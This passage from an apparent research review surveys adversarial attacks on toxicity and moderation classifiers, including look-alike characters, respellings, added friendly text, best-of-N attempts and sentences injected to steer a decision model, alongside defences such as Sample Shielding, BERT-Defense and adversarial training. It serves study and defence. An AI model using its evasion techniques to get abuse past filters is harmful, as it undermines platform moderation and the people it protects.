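The paper's abstract reports the highest of these, 45.99% before rounding. Against two smaller models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, VDBA succeeded on 42% to 52% of texts. The 52% is a success rate, although the abstract describes it as an improvement. The best rival attack reached 46% in the same test, and VDBA led by 2 to 6 percentage points across all four datasets and both models.

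The rival attacks could use the victim's scores and gradients but were limited to 35 queries per text. That leaves few queries for attacks that first rank the words, while VDBA could query its own substitute models without limit. The comparison therefore doesn't show that VDBA would beat a well-designed attack with access to the victim model.

Labels are also easier to change when there are five or six of them. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if it changes the victim model's label, so a move from "positive" to "very positive" counts. They calculate the success rate over all altered texts, including any that the victim model mislabelled before they were altered. Their similarity limit relies on an automatic measure, and they report no human check that the altered texts kept their correct labels.

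Their own experiments suggest that the number of labels matters a lot. They ran the attack on the same film-review sentences but changed the data used to train the victim model, a version of RoBERTa.

| Victim's training data | Number of labels | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions in online comments | 28 | 85.7% |
| Film reviews | 5 | 45.0% |
| Sentiment in financial news | 3 | 33.8% |
| Types of question | 6 | 19.4% |

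Among the three models trained to recognise sentiment or emotion, the attack success rate rose with the number of labels. The low rate for the question classifier shows that attacks transfer less well when the victim model has learned a different kind of task. Wang and colleagues did not test a toxicity filter that returns only "flagged" or "not flagged", which has fewer labels than any of these models.

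It is unclear how much the clusters contribute. With only five texts to cluster, the attack succeeded on 27% to 45% of texts, or 63% to 87% of its success rate with the full collection. A substitute can learn very little from five texts, so much of the success may come simply from making noticeable changes to texts near the border between two labels. A test that changed words at random, with the same similarity limit, would help settle this, but the paper does not report one.

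The clusters could also mislead someone attacking a toxicity filter. Clustering separates texts by their largest differences, so it might split a mixed set of posts into football and politics. An attacker relying on a substitute trained on those groups would change sports words instead of insults.

VDBA shows that a query-free attack can also be blind, since its substitutes use no information about the victim model. But the researchers had slightly more information than a real attacker would, because they chose the number of rounds and the attack methods after comparing success rates on the victim models.

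### Sample Shielding, a defence against finished texts

Penalising accounts for repeated flags and detecting similar posts don't work against an attacker who sends only one finished text. Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, designed a defence for this case. They tested it under the worst case for the platform, where the attacker has an exact local copy of its classifier.

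Their defence, Sample Shielding, relies on most attacks changing few words. It draws 100 random samples from a text, each containing 30% of the words, classifies each sample and takes a majority vote. If an attacker has changed two words in a 20-word text, a sample of six words has about a 48% chance of missing both. Many of the other samples will contain only one of the changes, which may not be enough to fool the classifier.

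Rusert and Srinivasan tested four attacks, including TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and TextBugger, on three classifiers of reviews and news. Without the Sample Shielding defence, most combinations of attack and classifier had a success rate above 90%. When the platform used the defence and the attacker didn't know, the rate fell to between 13% and 36%. The defence lowered the classifiers' accuracy on unaltered texts by up to seven percentage points, and the platform had to run its classifier 100 times for each text.

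Attackers who knew about the defence did worse. Rusert and Srinivasan let them add Sample Shielding to their local copy, with 30 samples instead of 100 to save time. Their success rate against the platform was then 10% or less in 35 of 36 combinations and 15% in the other.

Attacks that fool the local copy often fail on the platform because the samples are random. An attack stops when the copy misclassifies the text, but this may only mean that one set of samples happened to favour the attacker. The platform draws new samples and usually classifies the text correctly. Against BERT on film reviews, TextFooler fooled the attacker's own shielded copy 78% of the time, but only 6% of its attacks worked on the platform.

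Knowing about the defence doesn't harm an attacker, who can ignore it and run the ordinary attack, which succeeded at least 13% of the time. A better plan would be to test each version of the text on many sets of samples and keep altering it until it passes nearly all of them. Rusert and Srinivasan expect attackers to respond by changing more words, which is more likely to distort the meaning. The 10% figure therefore shows how poorly existing attacks cope with randomness, and an attack designed for this defence could do better.

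Sample Shielding may also work better on reviews than on abuse. A bad review usually contains several negative phrases, so most samples include at least one of them, but an insult may depend on a single word that 70% of the samples leave out. In the toy message, only 16 of the 56 possible three-word samples score 0.45 or more, so a majority vote would let even the unaltered message through.

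## Blind attacks: altering text without any feedback

Without feedback or a substitute model to practise on, a blind attacker can judge an altered text only by reading it. Other attackers use feedback to find which words affect the classifier's output and to learn when they have changed enough. A blind attacker can guess which words matter by choosing those a person would find abusive, but cannot tell when the changes are sufficient. The attacker therefore has to change as much as readers will tolerate and hope that the classifier handles the changes less well than they do.

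This can work because people recognise a damaged word from its shape, its sound and the rest of the sentence. Models such as BERT instead split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and a respelled word may break into pieces that rarely appeared together in the model's training data. Attackers are imperfect judges of whether others can read the altered message, because knowing what it says makes it easier to decipher.

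### One attempt against the toy filter

The toy filter lets the eight-word message through if the attacker alters either A and at least one of B, C and D, or all three of B, C and D.

Three of the 28 possible pairs of words work, so an attacker who alters two words at random has a 10.7% chance of success. Now suppose the attacker can tell that A, B, C and D are the suspicious words. The same three pairs are among the six that these words form, so altering two of them at random has a 50% chance of success, and altering all four always works.

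| Words altered | Chosen at random from all eight | Chosen from A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10.7% | 50% |
| 3 | 28.6% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 6 | 89.3% | – |
| 7 | 100% | – |

A blind attacker who recognises the suspicious words needs three alterations to be certain of success, while one who picks words at random needs seven. The score-based attacker needed only two, but used 11 queries to find them. The blind attacker's extra changes make the message harder to read.

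An attacker who alters every suspicious word may still fail to fool a real filter, because the filter may also give weight to words that look harmless to a person.

### VIPER: replacing characters with look-alikes

VIPER, the attack by Eger and colleagues, makes a separate random decision for each character. With probability p, it replaces the character with one of up to 20 look-alikes. The researchers drew up three sets of look-alikes:

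- The first compares pictures of the characters, each 24 by 24 pixels, and picks those with the most similar pixels. It sometimes replaces a letter with a different letter of similar shape.
- The second uses the official names in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, and picks characters whose names refer to the same letter.
- The third, which they call "easy", has one replacement for each letter, the same letter with an added accent or similar mark.

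VIPER changes each character with probability p, so it alters long words more often than short ones. The probability that it changes at least one character in a word of L letters is 1 − (1 − p)^L, which is 41% for a five-letter word when p is 0.1. If every word in the toy message had five letters, VIPER would get the message past the filter in 37% of attempts when p is 0.1 and in 75% when p is 0.2.

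To check that people could still read the altered text, Eger and colleagues asked six people to type out the original sentences. Even when VIPER replaced 80% of the characters, the participants got at least 93% of the characters right with every set. With the easy set, they restored 75% of the sentences perfectly, compared with 72.5% of unaltered sentences that they copied without mistakes. People found the easy set much simpler to read than the set based on Unicode names, but the programs did about equally badly with both.

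Performance on toxicity classification fell less than on the other three language tasks in the study. It dropped by 30% only when VIPER replaced 90% of the characters.

For individual toxic comments, Eger and colleagues added up the filter's six outputs to get a "toxicity level" and counted an attack as successful if this level fell at all. With p at 0.1, VIPER succeeded on 24.1% of toxic comments. This is not the share of comments that got past a filter, because even a fall from 3.29 to 3.28 would count as a success.

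They then listed 20 offensive words by hand and found that VIPER had altered at least one of them in 55% of the successful attacks. This fits the toy example, where aiming at suspicious words raises the chance of success from 10.7% to 50%. But they don't say how often VIPER altered a listed word in failed attacks, so the 55% could be close to chance. With p at 0.1, VIPER alters a given five-letter word 41% of the time, and at least one of two such words 65% of the time, whether or not the attack succeeds.

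The individual examples are more persuasive. Changing an abusive word lowered one comment's toxicity level from 3.29 to 0.11, while changing "he" in another comment raised that comment's level only from 3.26 to 3.39.

### Ten kinds of noise in Zéroe

Eger and Benz collected ten kinds of character changes in a benchmark called Zéroe. They consider such changes more realistic on social media than paraphrases, and they chose most of the ten because people can usually still read the altered text. Readers can cope with words whose inner letters are shuffled, for example, and people have long left out vowels in text messages. The exception is shuffling all the letters, which they included for completeness.

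Two probabilities control the attacks. The first, p, is the share of words that the attack tries to alter. The second, φ, applies only to some attacks and is the chance of altering each character in a chosen word. Eger and Benz always set φ equal to p, so the look-alike attack replaces about 4% of all letters at the low level of 0.2 (0.2 × 0.2), 25% at 0.5, and 64% at the high level of 0.8.

Truncation, by contrast, removes one letter from each chosen word at every level. Its high level makes four times as many changes as its low level, compared with 16 times as many for the look-alike attack, so the same level can mean very different amounts of damage.

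The victim model was RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, trained on a public collection of toxic comments. Before any attack, it had an AUC of 0.93, which measures how well a classifier ranks toxic comments above harmless ones (1 is perfect and 0.5 is random).

| Attack | What it does | Low (0.2) | Middle (0.5) | High (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | Replaces characters with look-alikes | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
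| Inserted symbols | Puts punctuation or spaces inside words | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Full shuffle | Puts all letters in random order | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Missing vowels | Removes the vowels | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Inner shuffle | Shuffles all but the first and last letters | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Truncation | Removes the last letter | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Keyboard typos | Swaps in letters from neighbouring keys | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
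| Natural typos | Uses errors from Wikipedia's edit history | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Joined words | Removes spaces between words | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Phonetic | Respells words by sound | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Look-alike characters lowered RoBERTa's score the most, and at the high level the model ranked comments no better than chance. Inserted symbols came second, lowering the score by 27 points at the high level. Eger and Benz report this drop as 30 points because they express each score as a share of the score without an attack. They attribute the success of both attacks partly to the way RoBERTa splits text. Unfamiliar characters break a word into more tokens, so a long comment may exceed the model's length limit and lose its ending.

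Typing errors and joined words did less harm to toxicity classification than to the two other tasks in the benchmark, possibly because the comments RoBERTa was trained on already contained many of them.

Phonetic spelling lowered performance by only two points here, and by at most about 10 on any of the three tasks. This is weak evidence about the respellings that people invent, because the program often returned a word unchanged. Keller and colleagues, who used Zéroe, found its phonetic attack too weak and wrote a stronger one. Eger and Benz found that the damage grew roughly in line with the amount of text changed, whatever the kind of change.

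### Why a fall in AUC is not a success rate

AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, but the attack success rate does, because it is based on verdicts. An invented set of two toxic and two harmless comments shows that either measure can change without the other. The filter again flags scores of 0.45 or more.

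| | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | AUC | Toxic comments that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.10 | 1 | None |
| All scores halved | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.10, 0.05 | 1 | Both |
| Harmless scores raised | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.95, 0.90 | 0 | None |

In the second row, the attack succeeds every time but AUC doesn't change, because the toxic comments still rank above the harmless ones. In the third row, AUC falls to its minimum although no abuse gets through.

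The third row matters for Zéroe because the benchmark alters harmless comments as well as toxic ones, whereas someone disguising an insult alters only their own message. Some of the lost AUC may come from harmless comments that RoBERTa began to rate as toxic once they were garbled, which would be a nuisance for a platform but wouldn't help the attacker. The 27 points lost to inserted symbols therefore can't be compared with TextBugger's 60.1% success rate against Perspective.

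### Adding friendly text

An attacker can also leave the abusive words unchanged and surround them with friendly ones. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023, *No offence, Bert*) added strongly positive words from a public dictionary before or after a short hostile phrase. They expected people to skip the extra words but classifiers to take them into account.

Whether adding harmless words gets a message past a filter depends on how the filter combines word scores. The toy filter adds up weights, and harmless words add nothing, so they can't lower the total. A filter that averaged word scores would be easier to fool. If a message's eight words averaged 0.80, adding seven words that each scored 0 would lower the average to 6.4/15, or 0.43, which is below the threshold.

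Berezin and colleagues tried the attack in English on a range of freely available classifiers. Eleven of them scored the hostile phrase above 0.5, and adding nine words brought eight of those scores below 0.5. One of the other classifiers needed 23 added words, and another still rated the text as strongly toxic after 252.

The scores did not always fall steadily. One RoBERTa-based classifier's score stayed at about 1.00 with up to seven added words, dropped to 0.03 with eight, and rose to 0.59 with nine. An attacker who saw the scores would stop at eight, but a blind attacker wouldn't know that the ninth word had caused the text to be flagged again.

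The commercial services were less vulnerable than the paper suggests. Perspective's score fell only from 0.90 with one added word to 0.85 with 16. The score from the older version of OpenAI's moderation service fell from 0.64 to 0.27, while the newer version's fell from 0.95 to 0.72. With a threshold of 0.5, only the older OpenAI version's classification would have changed.

Adding whole sentences worked better than adding unconnected words. One positive sentence from a film review lowered one classifier's score from 0.96 to 0.001. But all these scores come from one or two short phrases, so they don't show how often the attack succeeds. A three-word insult is also probably much easier to dilute than an ordinary comment.

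Berezin and colleagues had similar results in a larger test. They attacked a DistilBERT classifier on a public collection of comments and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of toxic comments it caught with the share of its flags that were correct. Adding fifty words lowered the score only from 0.80 to 0.79. Adding fifteen sentences lowered it to 0.44, but each sentence had at least 100 characters, so the attacker had to add at least 1,500 characters of praise to each comment.

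### Correcting the spelling before classifying

A platform can repair a text before classifying it. The simplest repair uses a table of look-alikes. Eger and colleagues replaced every unusual character with the ordinary letter it most resembled, which almost completely undid the easy version of VIPER. This repair worked less well on the more varied look-alikes, some of which look little like the original letter.

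Misspellings made of ordinary letters need a different method. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) trained a neural network to recognise words with added, missing, swapped or mistyped letters and placed it in front of the classifier. They tested it with a BERT model that classified texts as positive or negative. Changing one well-chosen character in each text cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and adding the word-recognition network raised it to 75%.

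That recovers about two thirds of the loss. The attacker in this test searched for the most damaging character edit, so it was not blind, and a random typo would have done less harm. Pruthi and colleagues also found that recognising words more accurately did not always make the classifier more robust.

Keller and colleagues found that this network did poorly on Zéroe, which includes changes it had not met in training, such as look-alikes and joined words. Their own method, BERT-Defense, needs no training on attacks. It restores a sentence as follows:

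1. It compares each damaged word with the entries in BERT's dictionary and counts how many characters it would have to insert, delete, replace or swap to get from one to the other. It also considers splitting the word in two, in case the attacker removed a space.
2. It turns these counts into probabilities, so that entries needing fewer changes become more likely.
3. It hides one position in the sentence and asks BERT which words would fit there. It multiplies BERT's probabilities by those from the spelling, then moves to another position, making twice as many rounds as there are tokens.
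4. If several ways of dividing the sentence into words remain, it uses GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, to help choose the one that reads most naturally.

Suppose a damaged word has two candidates, X one change away and Y two. Based on spelling alone, X has a probability of 73% and Y 27%. If BERT scores Y's fit with the sentence nine times as high as X's, multiplying these scores by the spelling probabilities and rescaling gives X 23% and Y 77%, so the method picks Y even though X is closer in spelling.

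Keller and colleagues also built an adapted version that uses knowledge of the attacks. It gives smaller penalties for replacing a character with a look-alike, deleting a symbol repeated within a word, and adding vowels to a word that has none. It also recognises words with shuffled letters. The table shows the average number of single-character corrections each restored sentence still needed when p was 0.3.

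| Attack | Spelling checker | Network by Pruthi's team | BERT-Defense | BERT-Defense, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes | 8.5 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Missing vowels | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 3.0 |
| Inner shuffle | 9.3 | 7.0 | 9.9 | 2.8 |
| Phonetic, stronger version | 8.3 | 11.3 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| Two random attacks in turn | 12.0 | 13.9 | 11.5 | 6.7 |

By this measure, the general version was often no better than a spelling checker. It did much better on an automatic measure of meaning, because it searches for a sentence that makes sense, not just the nearest word.

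Keller and colleagues compared it with 27 crowdworkers, who each restored about 60 sentences after seeing three examples. The general version did slightly worse than the crowdworkers, and the adapted version did about as well. People were better at phonetic spellings but had trouble with fully shuffled words.

These results concern restored sentences, so they don't show how many toxic comments a filter would catch after repair. Keller and colleagues point out that a classifier may label a sentence correctly even if part of it is missing, which would make classification easier than restoration. But when BERT-Defense fails, it tends to produce a fluent sentence with a different meaning, and a filter could then miss an insult or flag a harmless remark. It also introduces some errors into undamaged text. At eight seconds per sentence on the researchers' desktop computer, repairing a million sentences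 would take about three months.

### Training on altered text

Adversarial training avoids a separate repair step. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, distinguishes two forms of it. One changes a particular model's training objective to account for the alterations that would harm it, and the other trains a model on altered examples. Eger and Benz used the second form and tested it in two ways. In the first, they trained RoBERTa on the same kind of noise they later used to attack it. They call this unrealistic because a platform would have to know in advance what attackers would do.

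In the second test, which was leave-one-out, they trained the model on nine of the ten attacks and tested it on the tenth. This resembles a platform facing a new attack. The figures are AUC at the high level.

| Attack | No defence | Trained on the other nine attacks | Trained on the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Inserted symbols | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Full shuffle | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
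| Missing vowels | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Truncation | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Training on other attacks recovered much of the loss, although look-alikes still lowered performance considerably. Some of the gain was unrelated to the attacks, because the retrained models also did better on unaltered comments, with an AUC of about 0.96 instead of 0.93.

Models trained on any one attack other than truncation scored between 0.93 and 0.96 on truncated text, but oddly, the model trained on all nine attacks scored only 0.82. The paper does not explain the lower score, which may be a mistake.

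Berezin and colleagues found a similar limit with added text. A classifier trained on comments with added words caught only 68% of toxic comments when the attack added whole sentences. One trained on comments with added sentences caught 93% of toxic comments with added words, but 43% of the comments it flagged were not toxic.

### Character noise on newer models

Larger language models cope better with misspellings than the classifiers in these early studies. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), summarising earlier tests, describes GPT-4 as more robust than GPT-3.5, LLaMA and Vicuna, and close to human readers. Those tests concerned general language tasks, and newer models have since replaced all four.

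*SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tests moderation itself, using offensive Chinese text in which look-alike characters replace the originals. The variants were meant to let readers recover the intended phrase, since a model's failure on text that nobody can read is little evidence of how well it moderates. Where possible, models were given both the text and a picture of it. They made mistakes in reading the characters, working out the intended message, and judging it. A model can therefore misjudge a message even when it is given the same shapes that a human reader sees.

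*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports a true success rate for blind replacement, but against a RoBERTa-based detector of AI-written text, not a toxicity filter. The detector caught every text before the attack, which replaced a fixed share of the characters with look-alikes.

| Characters replaced | Texts that evaded detection | Detector's average score |
|---|---|---|
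| 5% | 13% | 0.87 |
| 10% | 32% | 0.68 |
| 15% | 40% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 41% | 0.59 |
| 30% | 41% | 0.58 |

Beyond about 15%, further replacements barely helped. The average score closely matches the share of texts still detected, which suggests that most individual scores were near 0 or 1. The attack seems to have worked completely on some texts and hardly at all on others, and a blind attacker couldn't tell which.

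*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) tested character changes on Laya, an open decision model that reads a text and chooses from a list of options. Laya is not a moderation model, and the 566 test texts were synthetic. On a version that the researchers had trained further, replacing 10% of the letters with look-alikes made 5.7% of the previously correct answers wrong. Replacing 30% made 19.7% wrong, and replacing every letter that had a look-alike made 57% wrong. Invisible characters made up to 72% wrong.

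The losses closely followed the increase in the number of tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across 16 kinds of change. That supports the explanation Eger and Benz gave for RoBERTa six years earlier.

Khan and P also compared defences against character tricks that made this version of Laya lose an average of 34.9% of its right answers. A cleaning program designed without these tricks in mind reduced the loss to 23.7%. Another, which they wrote using the list of tricks, reduced it to 1.5% without lowering overall accuracy on unaltered text. Adversarial training on other character noise lowered the loss by only 3.7 points.

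Cleaning works so well here because a program can map look-alikes back to ordinary letters and delete invisible characters. Simple rules like these can't restore missing vowels or correct phonetic spellings, so those changes still require a method like BERT-Defense or a classifier that can process the altered text directly.

### Fixed attempts and the best of several

Khan and P also measured how much an attacker gains by choosing between several attempts. They used 34 ready-made changes, mostly added sentences meant to steer Laya towards a particular wrong option. A single change, chosen without feedback, succeeded on 23.2% of texts on average. Khan and P then calculated how often at least one of several changes would have worked on the same text.

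| Changes tried | Laya after further training | Laya after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.2% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 53.9% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 65.3% | 26.2% |
| 34 | 87.0% | 57.9% |

Khan and P describe an attacker who sees Laya's probabilities, but its final choice is enough to tell which change worked. Using feedback to choose the best of 34 changes multiplied the success rate by about four on the first model and by 11 on the defended one. A test with one fixed change would therefore make the defence look much stronger than it is against an attacker who can keep trying.

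If each attempt had an independent 23.2% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 73% of the time. The actual figure is 53.9% because the changes tended to fail on the same texts. Repeated attempts help similarly against the toy filter. One random pair of alterations passes 10.7% of the time, but an attacker who can try five different pairs and see the verdicts has a 46% chance of finding one that works.

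The comparison on Laya left out attacks that only alter characters, and the sentences it added were meant to make the model choose a given answer, not to hide abuse. Its exact percentages therefore don't apply to a toxicity filter.

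## What people who post can learn about a filter, and what they do

A platform sees much more of its filter than its users do. For example, a website that uses Perspective gets a score for each comment, but the commenter sees only the consequence, which may be a warning, a removal, a smaller audience or nothing at all.

Someone with their own access to Perspective could have scored a comment before posting it on a site that used the service, though without knowing the site's threshold. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) names the New York Times, Reddit and the comment system Disqus among Perspective's users. Newcomers no longer have this option, because Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February 2026, ahead of the service's closure. People without access have to work out what the filter does from what happens to their posts.

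### Prompts, masks, removals and strikes

A prompt that asks the writer to reconsider before posting is the feedback most like the response to an ordinary query. It appears at once, nobody else has seen the text, and the writer can edit it and try again. But a platform may show the prompt at a lower score than the one at which it removes posts. If the toy filter prompts at 0.30 and removes at 0.45, the message with A and C altered scores 0.40, so the writer gets a warning about a text that would have stayed up.

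A filter that masks words can reveal more than its decision. The gaming platform Roblox often hides only part of a chat message, so a player who sees the masked version learns which words triggered the filter. A score-based attacker needs one query per word to learn the same thing. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) examines how players adapt. The researchers read 12,612 messages from 94 users, each with at least seven masked messages, and stopped when they found no new themes. A small group of users accounted for most of the moderated messages, so the study describes persistent players better than typical ones.

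A removal covers the whole post, which for a video includes the title, captions, speech and pictures. Its timing can be a clue to how the post was caught, because a flag that comes almost immediately is probably from a program. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Erika Marzano of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle says that TikTok sometimes flags the broadcaster's videos on drug policy or extremism that quickly.

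People who post may not notice a flag until it threatens their account. Srishti Garg, an Indian creator, told the Hindustan Times in August 2026 that she didn't know a platform had flagged one of her parody clips until she learned that three strikes could lead to suspension. She then deleted the clip. The newspaper links the flag to one rude word, but a single flag on a whole clip isn't enough to confirm that the word caused it.

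Most often, a post stays up and the person who posted it hears nothing from the platform. The post may have passed the filter, or the platform may not have checked it yet.

### What EU law requires platforms to explain

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes some of these signals clearer. Article 17, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces in full, applies to companies that host what their users post. A company that restricts a post because it is illegal or breaks the company's terms must give the user a statement of reasons, at the latest on the day the restriction begins. The duty covers removal, demotion (making a post less visible), stopped payments and suspended accounts. The statement must include:

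- what the company did and, where relevant, for how long;
- the facts it relied on and, where relevant, whether it acted on a report from someone else or on its own initiative;
- where applicable, how it used automated means to take the decision, and whether such means detected the post;
- the law or the term that the post allegedly broke, with an explanation;
- how the user can contest the decision.

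The details about reports and automated means matter most to someone trying to understand the filter, because they help distinguish a classifier's verdict from a moderator's decision or another user's complaint. But Article 17 doesn't require the company to reveal the score, the threshold or the words that raised the score. The writer of the toy message might learn only the verdict that a program detected an insult.

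The duty to explain applies only if the company has the user's contact details, and it excludes deceptive commercial content posted in large volumes. The official text from the Council of the EU (2022) mentions bots and fake accounts in connection with this exclusion, so a spammer who tests hundreds of versions of an advertisement may have no right to an explanation.

Online platforms also submit their statements of reasons to a public database. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the database's fields correspond to the information that Article 17 requires, and anyone can download the data or search the text of the statements. The data could show which rules a platform enforces automatically, but a statement that gives only the rule and the method of detection won't show which wording set off the filter.

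Appeals can mislead a poster about the filter. Article 20 of the Act gives users at least six months to complain free of charge, except on platforms run by the smallest companies. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform can't rely on automation alone. The outcome therefore shows what a person thought of the post. If a moderator restores the toy message, the filter will still score it 0.80 and flag the same words next time, unless the platform changes the filter.

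### Why a fall in views says so little

Reduced reach is even harder to interpret, because a post's audience depends on much more than moderation. According to The Star (2025), a creator whose video fails can't tell whether the algorithm penalized its wording or the video was just bad.

Low views are weak evidence that a platform has demoted a post. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one wording in ten leads to demotion, and that 80% of demoted posts and 30% of other posts get few views. Among 100 posts with different wordings, eight demoted posts and 27 others will get few views, so a post with few views has only a 23% chance of having been demoted. If three posts with the same wording all get few views, the probability rises to 68%, provided that nothing else connects their results. Usually something does, because posts with the same wording tend to be about the same subject, and the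 audience may have lost interest in it. A decision-based attack that needs nine clear decisions would therefore need many more posts if it had to rely on views.

The Digital Services Act should also help users tell whether a platform has restricted their posts. Its introductory text counts both demotion and "shadow banning", where a platform limits a user's visibility without the user knowing, as restrictions that need a statement of reasons. If a platform complies, a user in the EU who gets no statement can assume that a post did badly for some other reason. The cause could still be ordinary ranking, in which a platform shows a post to fewer people because it expects them to ignore it.

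Even an explicit notice may not identify any particular words. Tanaya Narendra, a doctor who makes sexual-health videos, told the Hindustan Times that Meta had informed her two years earlier that it would no longer recommend her account to people who didn't follow her. It had also flagged a handful of her videos for sexual content. She knew roughly why Meta had restricted her account, but not which words to avoid.

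### Algospeak and the beliefs behind it

Narendra didn't want to spend time on appeals, so she now misspells a common word in her subtitles and uses invented names for parts of the body. This is algospeak, the respelled or coded words that people use to avoid automated moderation.

Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, interviewed users about why they use algospeak. They found that users want to avoid what they see as unjust penalties and shadow banning when they post about harmless subjects that TikTok seems not to want, and that algospeak helps them do so but often makes it harder to create good content. Interviews are a good way to learn what users believe and why they change their language, but are less suited to showing that a coded word protected a particular video, because nobody knows what would have happened to the same video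 with the ordinary word.

Creators rarely find out either, so mistaken beliefs can last. Someone who always uses the coded word never learns whether the plain one would have passed. In the toy filter, a poster who alters A, B and E gets through every time and may conclude that E is dangerous, although E adds nothing to the score. Others never post the material at all. The comedian Danish Sait told the Hindustan Times that he filmed an episode in a gun shop but never uploaded it, because friends warned him that a platform might take down the video or his whole channel.

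Using a coded word also means that some readers won't understand it. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes this trade-off for someone spreading toxic messages, who wants as many people as possible to understand but has to change the language enough to avoid detection. Beyond a certain amount of change, algospeak becomes a private code, and most of the audience can no longer follow most of the conversation.

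If each coded word is unfamiliar to 20% of readers, independently of the others, and a reader must know all of them to follow the message, then 51% of readers can follow a message with three coded words and 41% can follow one with four. In the toy message, altering three of the four suspicious words is enough to pass the filter and just keeps a majority of readers, but altering the fourth as a precaution would lose that majority. Marzano's team at Deutsche Welle also considers its audience. The team publishes in 32 languages and prefers symbols, numbers and asterisks to euphemisms, because a euphemism may make sense only in one language or group.

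Few figures exist on how common coded language is. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examines 1,755 potentially harmful videos recommended to teenagers on the Chinese video apps Douyin and Kwai. It identifies 13 types of coded term and reports that they appeared in the titles, captions, on-screen text or speech of 11.05% of the videos, or about 194, which the paper describes as a conservative minimum.

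The same figure is a reason not to treat a surviving post as proof that a coded word works. Nearly nine in ten of these videos reached teenagers' feeds without any coded term that the researchers detected. The platforms may have missed many of them, whatever words the videos contained. The researchers also collected only videos that the apps were recommending, so the figure doesn't measure how often coded words fail.

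### Respellings collected from real posts

Le and colleagues collected respellings that people had already written, whereas most of the attacks described so far use changes researchers invented. Their program, ANTHRO, searched 18.3 million texts, including tweets, Reddit and news comments, Wikipedia discussions and search queries, and found more than 600,000 variants of words.

ANTHRO relies on the idea that a respelled word usually still sounds like the original. It gives each word a code by keeping the first letter or letters, dropping later vowels and replacing the remaining consonants with digits that stand for groups of similar sounds, so "Smith" and "Smyth" get the same code. It also recognises symbols that look like letters. Two spellings count as variants if they share a code and one can be turned into the other within a set number of single-character changes.

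Le and colleagues then checked whether people use the misspellings that other attacks produce. They generated variants of five offensive words and counted those that at least 50 different people had used on Reddit. They also generated variants of more than 3,000 offensive words and looked for them in 34 million news comments.

| Attack | Variants in use on Reddit | Variants found in news comments |
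|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |

ANTHRO has an advantage because its variants come from similar websites, and the Reddit figures for VIPER and DeepWordBug rest on only 31 variants each. Still, hardly anyone seems to make the changes VIPER makes, even though it is realistic in needing no access to the classifier.

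Human respellings did limited damage to Perspective when a program chose the words at random. On 200 toxic comments, what the researchers call Perspective's precision fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when the program respelled a quarter of each text, and to 0.82 when it respelled half. Since every comment was toxic, this figure is presumably the share that Perspective caught. The damage was much greater when the program searched for the most damaging respellings, guided by Perspective's scores or by those of a substitute BERT classifier. The share fell to 0.12 when the search also included TextBugger's misspellings.

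In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) built a test set from respellings that people had used online. They took toxic comments from a public collection, used a BERT classifier to find the word that mattered most in each, and replaced only that word. Five crowdworkers then compared each altered sentence with the original. After the researchers removed answers from workers who couldn't find the altered word, 1,707 of the 2,120 sentences remained, and the workers judged the respelling good in 1,339 of them. They rejected more than 30% of the respellings that dropped letters or used special characters, which suggests that these changes are harder to read.

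With a threshold of 0.5, Perspective detected 81.4% of the original sentences and 67.2% of the altered ones. No other model detected as many of the altered sentences; BERT came closest, at 55.7%. One well-chosen respelling therefore lowered Perspective's detection rate by about 14 percentage points, roughly as much as respelling half the text at random did in the earlier study, although the two studies used different collections of comments. The substitute classifier chose the word here, but a person could often choose the same one by picking the rudest.

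The best of four spelling checkers, Google's, restored the original word in 75.5% of the sentences, and the worst did so in 58.3%. Changes in capitalization were easy to undo, but Ye and colleagues point out that undoing them can erase meaning, since people sometimes use capitals to highlight an insult inside an ordinary word.

A classifier that encodes words by their sound resisted these respellings better. ANTHRO's attack succeeded on 72% of toxic comments against an ordinary BERT classifier and on 14% against a network that Le and colleagues trained on sound codes. When the attack could also use TextBugger's misspellings, which often change a word's sound, its success rate against that network rose to 86%.

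### Four people with the same message

These studies cover people with very different knowledge. Imagine four of them posting the eight-word toy message.

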